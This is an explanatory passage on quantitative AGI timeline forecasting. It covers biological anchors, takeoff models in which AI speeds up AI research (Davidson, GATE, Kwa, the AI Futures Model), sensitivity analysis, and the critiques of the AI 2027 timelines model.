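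The causal point is sound. If biologists discovered that neurons compute ten times as much as they had thought, Cotra's model would give a later date, though nothing would have changed at any AI company. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody dates AGI from the year when a computer could first draw 20 watts. But the brain might still be evidence about R, just as a barometer helps forecast storms without causing them. Its value as evidence depends on how efficiently AI training uses computation compared with a brain, which nobody knows for a system that doesn't exist yet. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) likens Cotra's method to averaging several reasonable-looking guesses, and sides with Yudkowsky against it.

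The objection does not apply to the other half of the model, which covers spending, chip prices and algorithms. These are causes of AI progress, and a government can use the model to estimate how a change in one of them would delay a given level of effective compute. By the criteria used earlier, the model has an explanatory structure, although its central parameter, which the anchors supply, is a matter of judgement.

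Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the report was useful for bounding timelines, not for pinpointing a year. He argued that AI models would soon be comparable in size to the human brain, and that if costs and spending followed Cotra's projections, even the long-horizon and evolution anchors could become affordable this century. This argument relies much less on biology, because it uses the brain only to estimate an amount of computation that would probably be enough. Epoch AI makes a related point. It describes training one huge model as an unusually brute-force method, so the date when that method would produce AGI is a "soft upper bound" on the date when any method would.

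Karnofsky's reply supports taking AGI this century seriously, but it doesn't support the 2050 estimate. The range from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² covers 28 powers of ten, or 70 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. The bound also fails if growth stops. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model was mostly a restatement of its assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since almost any requirement becomes affordable if prices fall for long enough.

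In 2025, John Crox's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Ajeya Cotra's forecasts with data collected by Epoch AI. It reports that physical training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined 10.7-fold. Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold in total, with faster growth before 2025 than after it. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she had expected to improve by only about 30% a year. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, because better algorithms and larger training runs often arrive together and their effects are hard to separate.

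GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020. Growth of 10.7-fold a year for six years would raise that to the equivalent of roughly 4 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms by 2026. This is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ and below the short-horizon anchor's 10³². At that rate, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the medium one in 2031 and the long one in 2033. Spending can't keep growing this fast indefinitely, so the later dates are the least reliable. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which accounts for AI's help with research, and got an AGI date of 2030.

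These figures support Yudkowsky's view of the direction of the error. They don't support his expectation that a new method would make the calculation obsolete, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that no such change had occurred by early 2026. They also make Karnofsky's bound matter more in practice, because at the measured rate, growth of 28 powers of ten takes 27 years instead of 70. It remains open whether the anchors were right. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says Cotra got the requirement seriously wrong, but growth in compute can't show that.

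Forecasters can keep the structure of Cotra's model without her biological anchors. According to the same essay, Kokotajlo discarded the anchors and used his own estimate of the computation AGI needs. One early user of her spreadsheet changed each parameter to his own best guess and got a median of around 2030. A critic asked why, if the method could give 2030 as easily as 2050, he didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and chosen parameters to match it. The user replied that working through the model had changed his intuition.

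## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Cotra's model uses a rate of algorithmic progress that she chose in advance. If AI systems do AI research, that rate depends on how capable they already are. Better AI takes over some research tasks, researchers get more done, and their discoveries make the next AI better. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses equations to explain why an explosion might not follow. Discoveries may keep getting harder to make, or researchers may run short of something that AI can't supply, such as chips for experiments.

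Suppose that doubling AI's efficiency raises research output by half. If the next doubling requires as much research as the last, it takes two-thirds as long, and progress accelerates. If it requires twice as much research, it takes a third longer, and progress slows even though AI is helping more. Any model of this feedback loop therefore needs one number for how much AI helps and another for how quickly discoveries get harder.

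### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long AI would take to get from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to doing all of them. Davidson kept Cotra's assumption that AI's abilities grow continuously with training compute, and added the loop:

1. Effective compute determines what share of research tasks AI can do.
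2. That share, together with the chips available for experiments and for running AI, determines how much research gets done.
3. Research makes software and hardware more efficient, but each gain makes the next one harder.
4. Greater efficiency raises effective compute, and the calculation returns to the first step.

According to Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that going from 20% to 100% will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Epoch AI programmed the model. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own parameters.

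Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy. Its rule for automation is

share of tasks automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (powers of ten gained / gap)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks that AI already does. The gap, an idea taken from Davidson, is the number of powers of ten between the effective compute at which automation starts to rise and the amount at which AI can do everything. If f₀ is 10% and the gap is four powers of ten, AI can do 55% of tasks after gaining two of them. Software efficiency S then follows

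growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−φ)

where I is spending on software research, θ sets the overall pace, λ is the benefit of extra spending and φ is how quickly discoveries get harder. With φ = 0.5, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth that the same spending buys. Hardware follows an equation of the same form. The economist Charles Jones published the original in 1995 as a model of innovation in general.

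In GATE, automation raises the economy's output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which lead to further automation. Several frictions slow this loop. Costs rise steeply when chip production expands quickly, and about 30% of existing computing power wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Better hardware designs help only new chips, while software improvements also help every chip already running.

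In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to maximize the value of households' consumption over time. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about markets, but companies with rivals and shareholders may invest quite differently.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040, and GATE's median parameters give 2034. Both models use the biological anchors method to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, so they depend on the least certain estimate in Cotra's model.

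### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers behind the time-horizon study, published a much smaller model in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* leaves out the wider economy and has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

The symbols mean:

- S is software efficiency, and S′ is the amount it gains per year.
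- L is human research labour.
- C is compute, so C × S is effective compute.
- f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI has automated.
- α and ζ are the returns to extra labour and extra compute.
- β is how quickly software improvements get harder. If β is 0.65, each doubling of S means that the same percentage growth takes 1.57 times as much research output.
- E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks.
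- v is how fast automation rises with effective compute.

The term L/(1 − f) makes the unautomated tasks the bottleneck. Suppose 100 researchers share 100 necessary tasks of equal length. If AI takes over 50 tasks, the researchers can put two people on each of the other 50 and finish in half the time. If AI takes over 90, each remaining task gets ten people. The speed-up is 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at f = 0.5, 10 at f = 0.9 and 100 at f = 0.99. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Kwa assumes that AI does its own tasks so fast that they never hold up the work, and that extra AI work on those tasks can't replace human work on the others.

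A tenfold speed-up in labour raises research output less than tenfold, because research also needs compute. If α, the exponent on labour, is 0.21, about the middle of Kwa's range, the speed-up raises output by a factor of 10^0.21, or 1.6. If ζ, the exponent on compute, is 0.69, a tenfold increase in compute raises output by a factor of 4.9.

| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
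| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| α/(α + ζ), labour's share of the returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ, the combined returns | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

Kwa took these values from other timeline models and from asking around, and calls them "basically educated guesses". He drew random sets of values from the ranges and ran the equations for each set. The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. In most runs, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035.

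The date can be checked roughly by hand. The second equation can be rewritten as f/(1 − f) = (C × S/E)^v. If AI automates a third of the tasks in January 2026, the left side is 0.5 then and rises to 99 when AI automates 99% of them, a 198-fold increase. With 1/v at 2.85, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 198^2.85, about 3.5 million. With software growing fivefold and compute 2.6-fold a year, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so this takes just under six years, until late 2031. Kwa's median is later partly because compute growth slows after 2029.

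The first equation gives the effect of the loop. Over the first year, with the same middle values, extra researchers multiply the growth rate of software by 1.16, extra compute by 1.93 and extra automation by 1.08, but the increasing difficulty of discoveries multiplies it by 0.37. The product is about 0.9, so software progress slows by about 10%. Without the increase in automation, it would slow by about 15%. At this early stage, growth in compute does far more than the loop to sustain progress.

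In the earlier chip export case, a shortage of chips also slows algorithmic progress. In the model, if limits cut compute growth to 1.6-fold a year, software progress slows by about 30% in the first year.

### The AI Futures Model

By Kwa's count, the AI Futures Model of December 2025 has 33 parameters. It simulates AI development at a leading company in three stages.

The first stage ends with the arrival of the automated coder. The modellers guess what time horizon such a system would need, then extend METR's trend to estimate the effective compute at which AI would reach it. Cotra's model based its compute estimate on the brain instead of a benchmark. The arrival date depends on how fast effective compute grows, which the model calculates from the company's chips, its staff and AI's help with coding.

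The modellers also favour a trend in which each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle this, and left them out because assuming such a trend can move the date by decades.

In the second stage, AI improves at research taste until it reaches the level of the Superhuman AI Researcher. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments limits the benefit of the extra code.

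In the third stage, AI has replaced the human researchers, and each improvement in its research taste helps it find the next. With median parameters, and without more chips or better coding, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, improving taste alone makes each doubling take less time than the last.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Choosing the equations also takes judgment. Kwa's automation curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so people are always the bottleneck. The AI Futures Model's curve for coding approaches 105%, so it crosses 100% and allows full automation. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but the AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that people would always stay better at some important coding tasks.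 Present data can't show which curve is right, because the two differ most at levels of automation that nobody has yet observed.

### Later dates from new equations

The AI Futures Project's new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, which was behind *AI 2027*. The group attributes more of this change to better modelling than to new evidence. The modellers hadn't noticed that the old equations treated software progress as if it never got harder. The equations also left out the compute that experiments need and assumed too much help from AI before full automation. Correcting the assumption about AI's help and adding experiments account for about three years of a five-year delay.

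These corrections show how much uncertainty a simulation can leave out. When modellers draw random parameters, the spread of dates reflects their doubts about the numbers but assumes the equations are correct. Under the old model, a superhuman coder had a 50% chance of arriving before a certain date, but under the new one the chance is 9%. Widening the parameter ranges in the old model would not have revealed the missing causes. The published range of dates from any one of these models is therefore too narrow, by an amount nobody can calculate.

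### Changes to the model in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again, this time largely because of new evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Lifland's median for the automated coder went from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR re-estimated its trend and results from new systems came out, Lifland shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo shortened his to 4. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an automated coder needs, measured at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a change of opinion, since nobody had measured what an automated coder requires. With steady four-month doublings, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

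The August update from the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses coding uplift, as the simple extrapolation described earlier did. In the full model, today's uplift and its doubling time determine the shape of the automation curve, and the modellers use that curve to find the effective compute at which AI could replace all the coders.

The other method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and the modellers guess how much a company would earn when it has an automated coder. Each forecaster then averages the results of the three methods, giving uplift the most weight.

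The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift values. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

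Another change made the model more explanatory. In earlier versions, a company benefited from a software discovery immediately, but now it must first train a system that uses the discovery. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely and lets the modellers estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

### Measuring how much AI helps

Randomised trials could replace some of the guesses, because they compare work with AI to similar work without it. An influential trial with early-2025 tools found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. METR's later trial found a small speed-up, but people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. This problem will probably get worse as the tools improve.

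Surveys give higher figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers and the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey. They find the sizes of these gains hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

Company records depend less on impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progression from staff writing all the code themselves, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, compared with under 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent. The 80% figure can't be used as f in Kwa's model, where f = 0.8 would mean a fivefold speed-up, because coding is only part of research and an agent may write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

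Anthropic's engineers also merge about eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024. To convert this into research output, METR (2026) used the formula

research speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

which assumes that researchers spend half their time coding and get no faster at anything else. In this formula, extra code partly makes up for a shortage of other work. Under Amdahl's law it can't, and someone who codes eight times as fast gains only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.8 times. The same measurement therefore gives quite different values depending on the equation.

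Other records show how heavily companies use AI. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently values the agents, but the chart doesn't show how much research they produce.

Epoch AI tried to estimate output directly by having language models judge how long the daily contributions to OpenAI's Codex codebase would have taken an engineer without AI. It found signs that AI increased output, but says they are not causal evidence because nobody observed an engineer doing the same work without AI.

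### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would accelerate if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their condition is

r × u × k > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k is the number of points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. They estimate k at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. The condition then requires u to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means that the 4.5 points gained by doubling efficiency would have to roughly double research effort.

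They had almost no evidence for u, so they estimated it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up. That is about 9% per point, compounded, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At that rate, doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5, so each round of the loop is weaker than the last.

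Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only one input to research, so the true average is likely below 9%. But an average since early 2025 may understate the gain from the newest systems, because later points seem worth more than earlier ones.

The value of r is also doubtful. One of the studies they list estimates that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year when every part of development is included. If research effort still triples each year, r becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which would make the loop self-sustaining already. But effort may now be growing faster than that, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

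The calculation therefore can't settle whether the loop sustains itself. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the estimates as "very loose" and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out. METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that the loop has grown stronger, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without more chips and staff.

An acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI research improves only one. Even if that step eventually needs no compute, training will still need half as much as before. AI might also improve quickly at tasks that a computer can score, such as making code run faster, while its judgment in messier work improves slowly. An automated coder could then arrive well before AGI.

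Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would measure something close to α and ζ in Kwa's model. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

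### The six questions applied to the loop

| Question | GATE | Kwa's model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables that one can define without the date? | Compute and spending; the requirement for full automation only with independent grounds | Researchers and compute; f, given an agreed list of tasks | Compute, horizon and uplift; research taste is harder to define |
| A new date when a cause changes? | Yes, and investment responds | Yes, for labour and compute | Yes, for labour and compute |
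| Source of the numbers | Published estimates, fitting and judgment | Judgment, partly informed by data | Data for some, judgment for the rest |
| Results that the structure rules out | Efficiency above fixed ceilings | Full automation; runaway growth without runaway inputs | Few, since the loop can explode or fizzle out |
| Predictions before arrival | Investment, output and automation | Automation and software efficiency | Horizons, uplift and benchmark scores |
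| Data for a test | Later investment and growth | Almost none before 2025 | Almost none for the loop before 2025 |

All three models meet Woodward's requirement. GATE also partly answers Lucas's objection, since its planner would change investment in response to a tax on chips. Kwa's model fixes the paths of labour and compute in advance, so an analyst has to work out separately how companies would react to one.

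Testing the loop is harder. Kwa would like to run his model from an earlier date and compare the results with what happened, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that the loop, the main effect in the model, would hardly show. The AI Futures Model is also hard to contradict because it allows for both an explosion and a slowdown.

The step from AI capability to research output remains a black box in Machamer and colleagues' sense. Cunningham and colleagues say the form of this relation isn't obvious, because nobody understands well how humans and AI systems differ as researchers. The logistic curve is a convenient assumption, which Kwa chose as the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1. Explaining this step would require recording which research tasks AI takes over as it improves, and what then slows researchers down.

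## Finding which assumptions produce the date

Few readers have time to check all 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model. In a large model, most inputs usually have little effect on the predicted date, while one or two can move it by decades. An analyst can find the important ones through sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and seeing how much the date moves. Readers can then concentrate on where those few numbers came from.

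### Five steps with a small equation

Analysis B's equation, T = (R − E)/g, is simple enough to test by hand. With required effective compute R = 33, current effective compute E = 27 and yearly growth g = 1.2, all in powers of ten, it gave a wait of five years.

The first step is to list every number with its source and uncertainty. Suppose hardware and software records determine E so precisely that we can ignore its error. The analyst estimated g by fitting it to past growth, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and R by judgment, with a standard deviation of 3. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the middle.

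Next, the analyst changes each input alone by one standard deviation in both directions.

| Input | Shorter wait | Longer wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, at 30 and 36 | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 5 years |
| g, at 1.4 and 1.0 | 4.3 years | 6 years | 1.7 years |

Changing the inputs together can move the date further than these separate tests suggest. Raising R to 36 adds 2.5 years and lowering g to 1.0 adds one year, but doing both adds four, because each extra power of ten takes longer when g is lower. Such interactions are hard to foresee in large models, so analysts draw all the inputs at random thousands of times. In this example, about 2% of the draws would put R below 27, which would mean that developers already have enough effective compute for AGI. The analyst must decide how to handle those draws, as Epoch AI did when it lowered the probability of the smallest requirements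 in the Direct Approach.

The fourth step is to divide up the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. An input's contribution is roughly the square of its standard deviation multiplied by the change in T per unit of that input:

R: (3 × 1/1.2)² = 2.5² = 6.25

g: (0.2 × 6/1.2²)² ≈ 0.83² ≈ 0.69

R contributes 6.25 of the total variance of 6.94, or about 90%. Because the analyst sets R by judgment, the spread of dates is mostly opinion, however carefully the analyst has measured growth. Knowing g exactly would reduce the standard deviation of the wait only from 2.6 years to 2.5, while narrowing R to within 1 would reduce it to 1.2.

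These shares depend on the uncertainties the analyst stated. If an overconfident analyst gives R a standard deviation of 1, R contributes only half of the variance. If the analyst treats 33 as certain, R contributes nothing, although the date still depends on it. The separate tests should therefore include the numbers a modeller has treated as certain and try values outside the modeller's ranges.

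The last step is to replace the equation's structure. Suppose growth speeds up so that each power of ten takes 10% less time than the one before. The first still takes ten months, but all six take 3.9 years instead of five. Raising R from 30 to 36 now adds 2.1 years instead of five, and the wait would be only 8.3 years even if R were infinite. No value of g in the original equation produces this behavior.

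### The two methods behind AI 2027

An assumption of this kind largely determined the dates from the timelines model that the AI Futures Project released with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each supplied inputs for two methods.

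The *time-horizon-extension* method extrapolated METR's time-horizon trend, using the horizon at 80% success. It began with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. The simulation added some time for making the system cheap and fast, then shortened the total to account for AI's growing help with research.

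Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the last, before counting AI's help. He gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant and a 10% chance that each doubling would take longer than the last.

The *benchmarks-and-gaps* method started with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering. It then extended the time horizon to a lower threshold and added several further delays, such as the time AI would need to learn to handle larger, more complex software projects. With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon method gave a median of August 2027, and benchmarks-and-gaps gave December 2028.

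### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

The write-up described the shrinking doubling times in words but gave no equation. In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked one out. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

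The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after April 2025, in January 2029. The starting horizon and the required horizon therefore have little influence on the date. The table leaves out AI's help with research, and including it would make every date earlier.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Wait at a constant 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
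|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | A month and a half | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | Ten years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | Ten years | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds couldn't do anything useful, yet on this rule a superhuman coder is less than four years away. Peter Johnson, who examined the code, varied the simulation's starting horizon from 15 milliseconds to four hours and found that the dates hardly changed in the runs with shrinking doubling times. By the formula, that millionfold difference moves the arrival of a ten-year horizon by 11 months, compared with more than seven years if the doubling time were constant.

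The full simulation was less rigid, because the starting horizon does affect runs with a constant doubling time. titotal reports that when a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Lifland initially defended the model by pointing out that the medians moved, but later agreed that it behaved unreasonably for very low starting horizons.

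Johnson gave two more reasons why the dates stayed within a narrow range. The simulation assumed that AI's help would eventually speed up research many times over, which shortened the remaining wait. It also put no limit on the supply of chips for experiments or of AI labour, so a shortage of either could not delay the date.

The 45% weight matters because the median is the date by which half the runs have finished. If all the runs with shrinking doubling times finish early, only the fastest eleventh of the other runs is needed to reach half. In the simulation, not all the runs with shrinking doubling times finished early, because the forecasters' 80% range for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite horizon 25 to 90 months away. Even so, these runs influenced the median much more than anything METR had measured about current systems.

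The forecasters gave no uncertainty to their assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the variance method would have attributed none of the spread to it. But with a first doubling of 4.5 months, reaching a ten-year horizon takes 51 months if the reduction is 5%, 37 months if it is 10%, and 28 months if it is 15%. Lifland added uncertainty about this number in an update soon afterwards.

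### The case for shrinking doubling times

The 10% would be less of a problem if there were good reasons for it. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that the group's thinking on this point was underdeveloped in April 2025, but argues that the 45% weight was too low.

Its main argument is still that an AI system able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than steady doubling. The system need not solve every problem, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. But the argument assumes that a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such a system.

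Lifland tests the idea by imagining human coders who work 100 times as fast. Suppose a coder has only a 2% chance of completing some very long task in one attempt. If the attempts are independent and the coder can recognise a success, 100 attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The sped-up coder would exceed an 80% success rate even on a task that people nearly always fail. This result depends heavily on independence for the tasks people find hardest, because someone who fails through a misunderstanding may make the same mistake 100 times.

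The other argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, whereas tasks of many years depend more on planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes. Lifland expects these skills to carry over from one long task to another, so each further doubling of task length should require less additional progress. titotal doubts this for language models, which learn from examples, because far more tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones.

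The argument from infinite horizons is sound if one accepts its premises, but it is little help in predicting the next few years, because growth could remain exponential until AI is close to outperforming people on tasks of every length. The AI Futures Project considers such a late change less likely than a gradual one. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, whereas the simulation applied it from 15 minutes onwards.

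He later estimated how difficult doublings would be at different horizons before checking what his estimates implied for the equation. The estimates suggested that the equation was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He couldn't find a better function that was equally simple, so he kept the equation for the next model, with a central reduction of 8% instead of 10%. The group agrees with titotal that recent benchmark results aren't strong evidence for shrinking doubling times, but says they aren't strong evidence against them either.

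Johnson also suspected double counting. The write-up cited the faster recent growth in METR's data as one reason to expect doubling times to shrink. But the modellers separately assumed in the simulation that AI was already speeding up research, which might explain the same growth. Lifland replied that these were different causes and that both belonged in the model. That is a fair reason to include both, but the modellers can't count all of the recent speed-up as evidence for each.

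The AI Futures Project has a better answer to the nanosecond test. If the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI is, then an analyst who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. A system at 15 nanoseconds is 35.8 doublings below one at 15 minutes, so its first doubling should take

4.5/0.9^35.8 ≈ 196 months

and its horizon would become infinite only after 163 years. Halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes would make the first doubling five months and delay the infinite horizon by five months. With this change the starting horizon matters again. It leaves the 10% itself as uncertain as before.

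### Six curves through the same data

METR had only 11 data points at the time, too few to choose between different kinds of growth. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, and could hardly tell them apart over the measured years. When extended to 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving more weight to some of the data than to others. The table shows when each reaches the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

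| Assumed growth | A month and a half (Jurkovic) | Ten years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 curve with shrinking doubling times and AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of ten hours | Never | Never |

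Some of these dates have already passed, and titotal endorsed none of the curves, but the table still helps separate disagreements about an input (the required horizon) from disagreements about structure (the kind of growth). People who use the same curve but different required horizons get dates at most four years apart, while people who agree on the required horizon but expect different kinds of growth get dates ranging from 2026 to never. More research into what a superhuman coder has to do would help settle the required horizon, but it would do almost nothing to settle which kind of growth to expect.

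The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that one can draw many lines through the data, but still thought a forecast was worth publishing. It favoured complicated equations over simpler ones where a cause might matter, because the forecasters would otherwise have had to adjust for that cause by intuition.

### Checking what the code uses

An input may not come from where it appears to. The write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps method showed an S-shaped curve, fitted to RE-Bench scores, that reached the level of the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal read the code and found that it didn't contain the curve. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of dates directly. Jurkovic's 80% range was August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's was September 2025 to January 2031.

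The AI Futures Project replied that the curve had informed these estimates, that forecasters may reasonably adjust a trend they distrust, and that the dates differed from person to person, which already showed that judgment was involved. It edited the write-up to make this clearer. This matters for an audit because the date of that step was set by judgment, even though it appeared next to a fitted curve.

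The curve also depended on a guess about its ceiling, the level at which an S-shaped curve flattens out. A ceiling is very hard to estimate from data until growth has visibly slowed. The modellers assumed a ceiling of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the best humans. They tried values from roughly 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the ceiling had little effect on the date. But all of these values are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best humans on the test. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fitted curve had almost reached it already. A parameter can thus look unimportant because the analyst tested too narrow a range.

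Charts need the same check. The best-known graph in *AI 2027* showed a curve on which each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, but the simulation used 10%. Lifland confirmed that he had drawn the curve separately to give a rough idea of the model. The group later found an error in the curve's code, apologised, and published a version that included real simulation runs.

### Corrections that added two years

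titotal also found that the simulation handled AI's help with research in a strange way. Lifland had estimated that AI made progress 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the period in between, the code used the geometric mean, so halfway to the superhuman coder the speed-up was

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part above 1, which is the part that AI adds:

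1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Both formulas have the same starting and final values, so nobody could have found the mistake by checking the inputs. It showed up when titotal ran the equation backwards in time, a method the next section covers. Correcting this mistake alone moved the median later by nine months.

The AI Futures Project reports that, with Lifland's inputs, all the corrections and improvements suggested by titotal and Johnson, plus a few smaller ones of its own, moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

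The group reasonably calls the change substantial but normal for a young field and stresses that 30% is still a considerable probability. But the 27 months came largely from changes to the equations and code, and the model's original spread of dates did not account for errors of that kind.

One of the changes was open to dispute. In the original version, Lifland's doubling times either shrank from the start or never did. The update let the shrinking begin later, at a randomly drawn horizon, and raised the chance that it would eventually happen to about 90%. titotal saw no justification for growth that is exactly exponential up to some horizon and then accelerates. The change does come closer to Lifland's intuition about tasks of weeks and months, but he hadn't yet published his reasons when titotal wrote.

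### Where decisive assumptions belong

Johnson objected that the assumption with the most influence on the median appeared in a table and an appendix, while the public discussion was about the date. He had no objection to publishing a speculative model, but he thinks modellers should begin with the assumptions that constrain the result most and publish tests of what happens without them. The blogger Nostalgebraist has made the same point about Cotra's biological anchors and about *AI 2027*. If one assumption nearly settles the answer, a reader who rejects it gains little from estimates for the other parameters.

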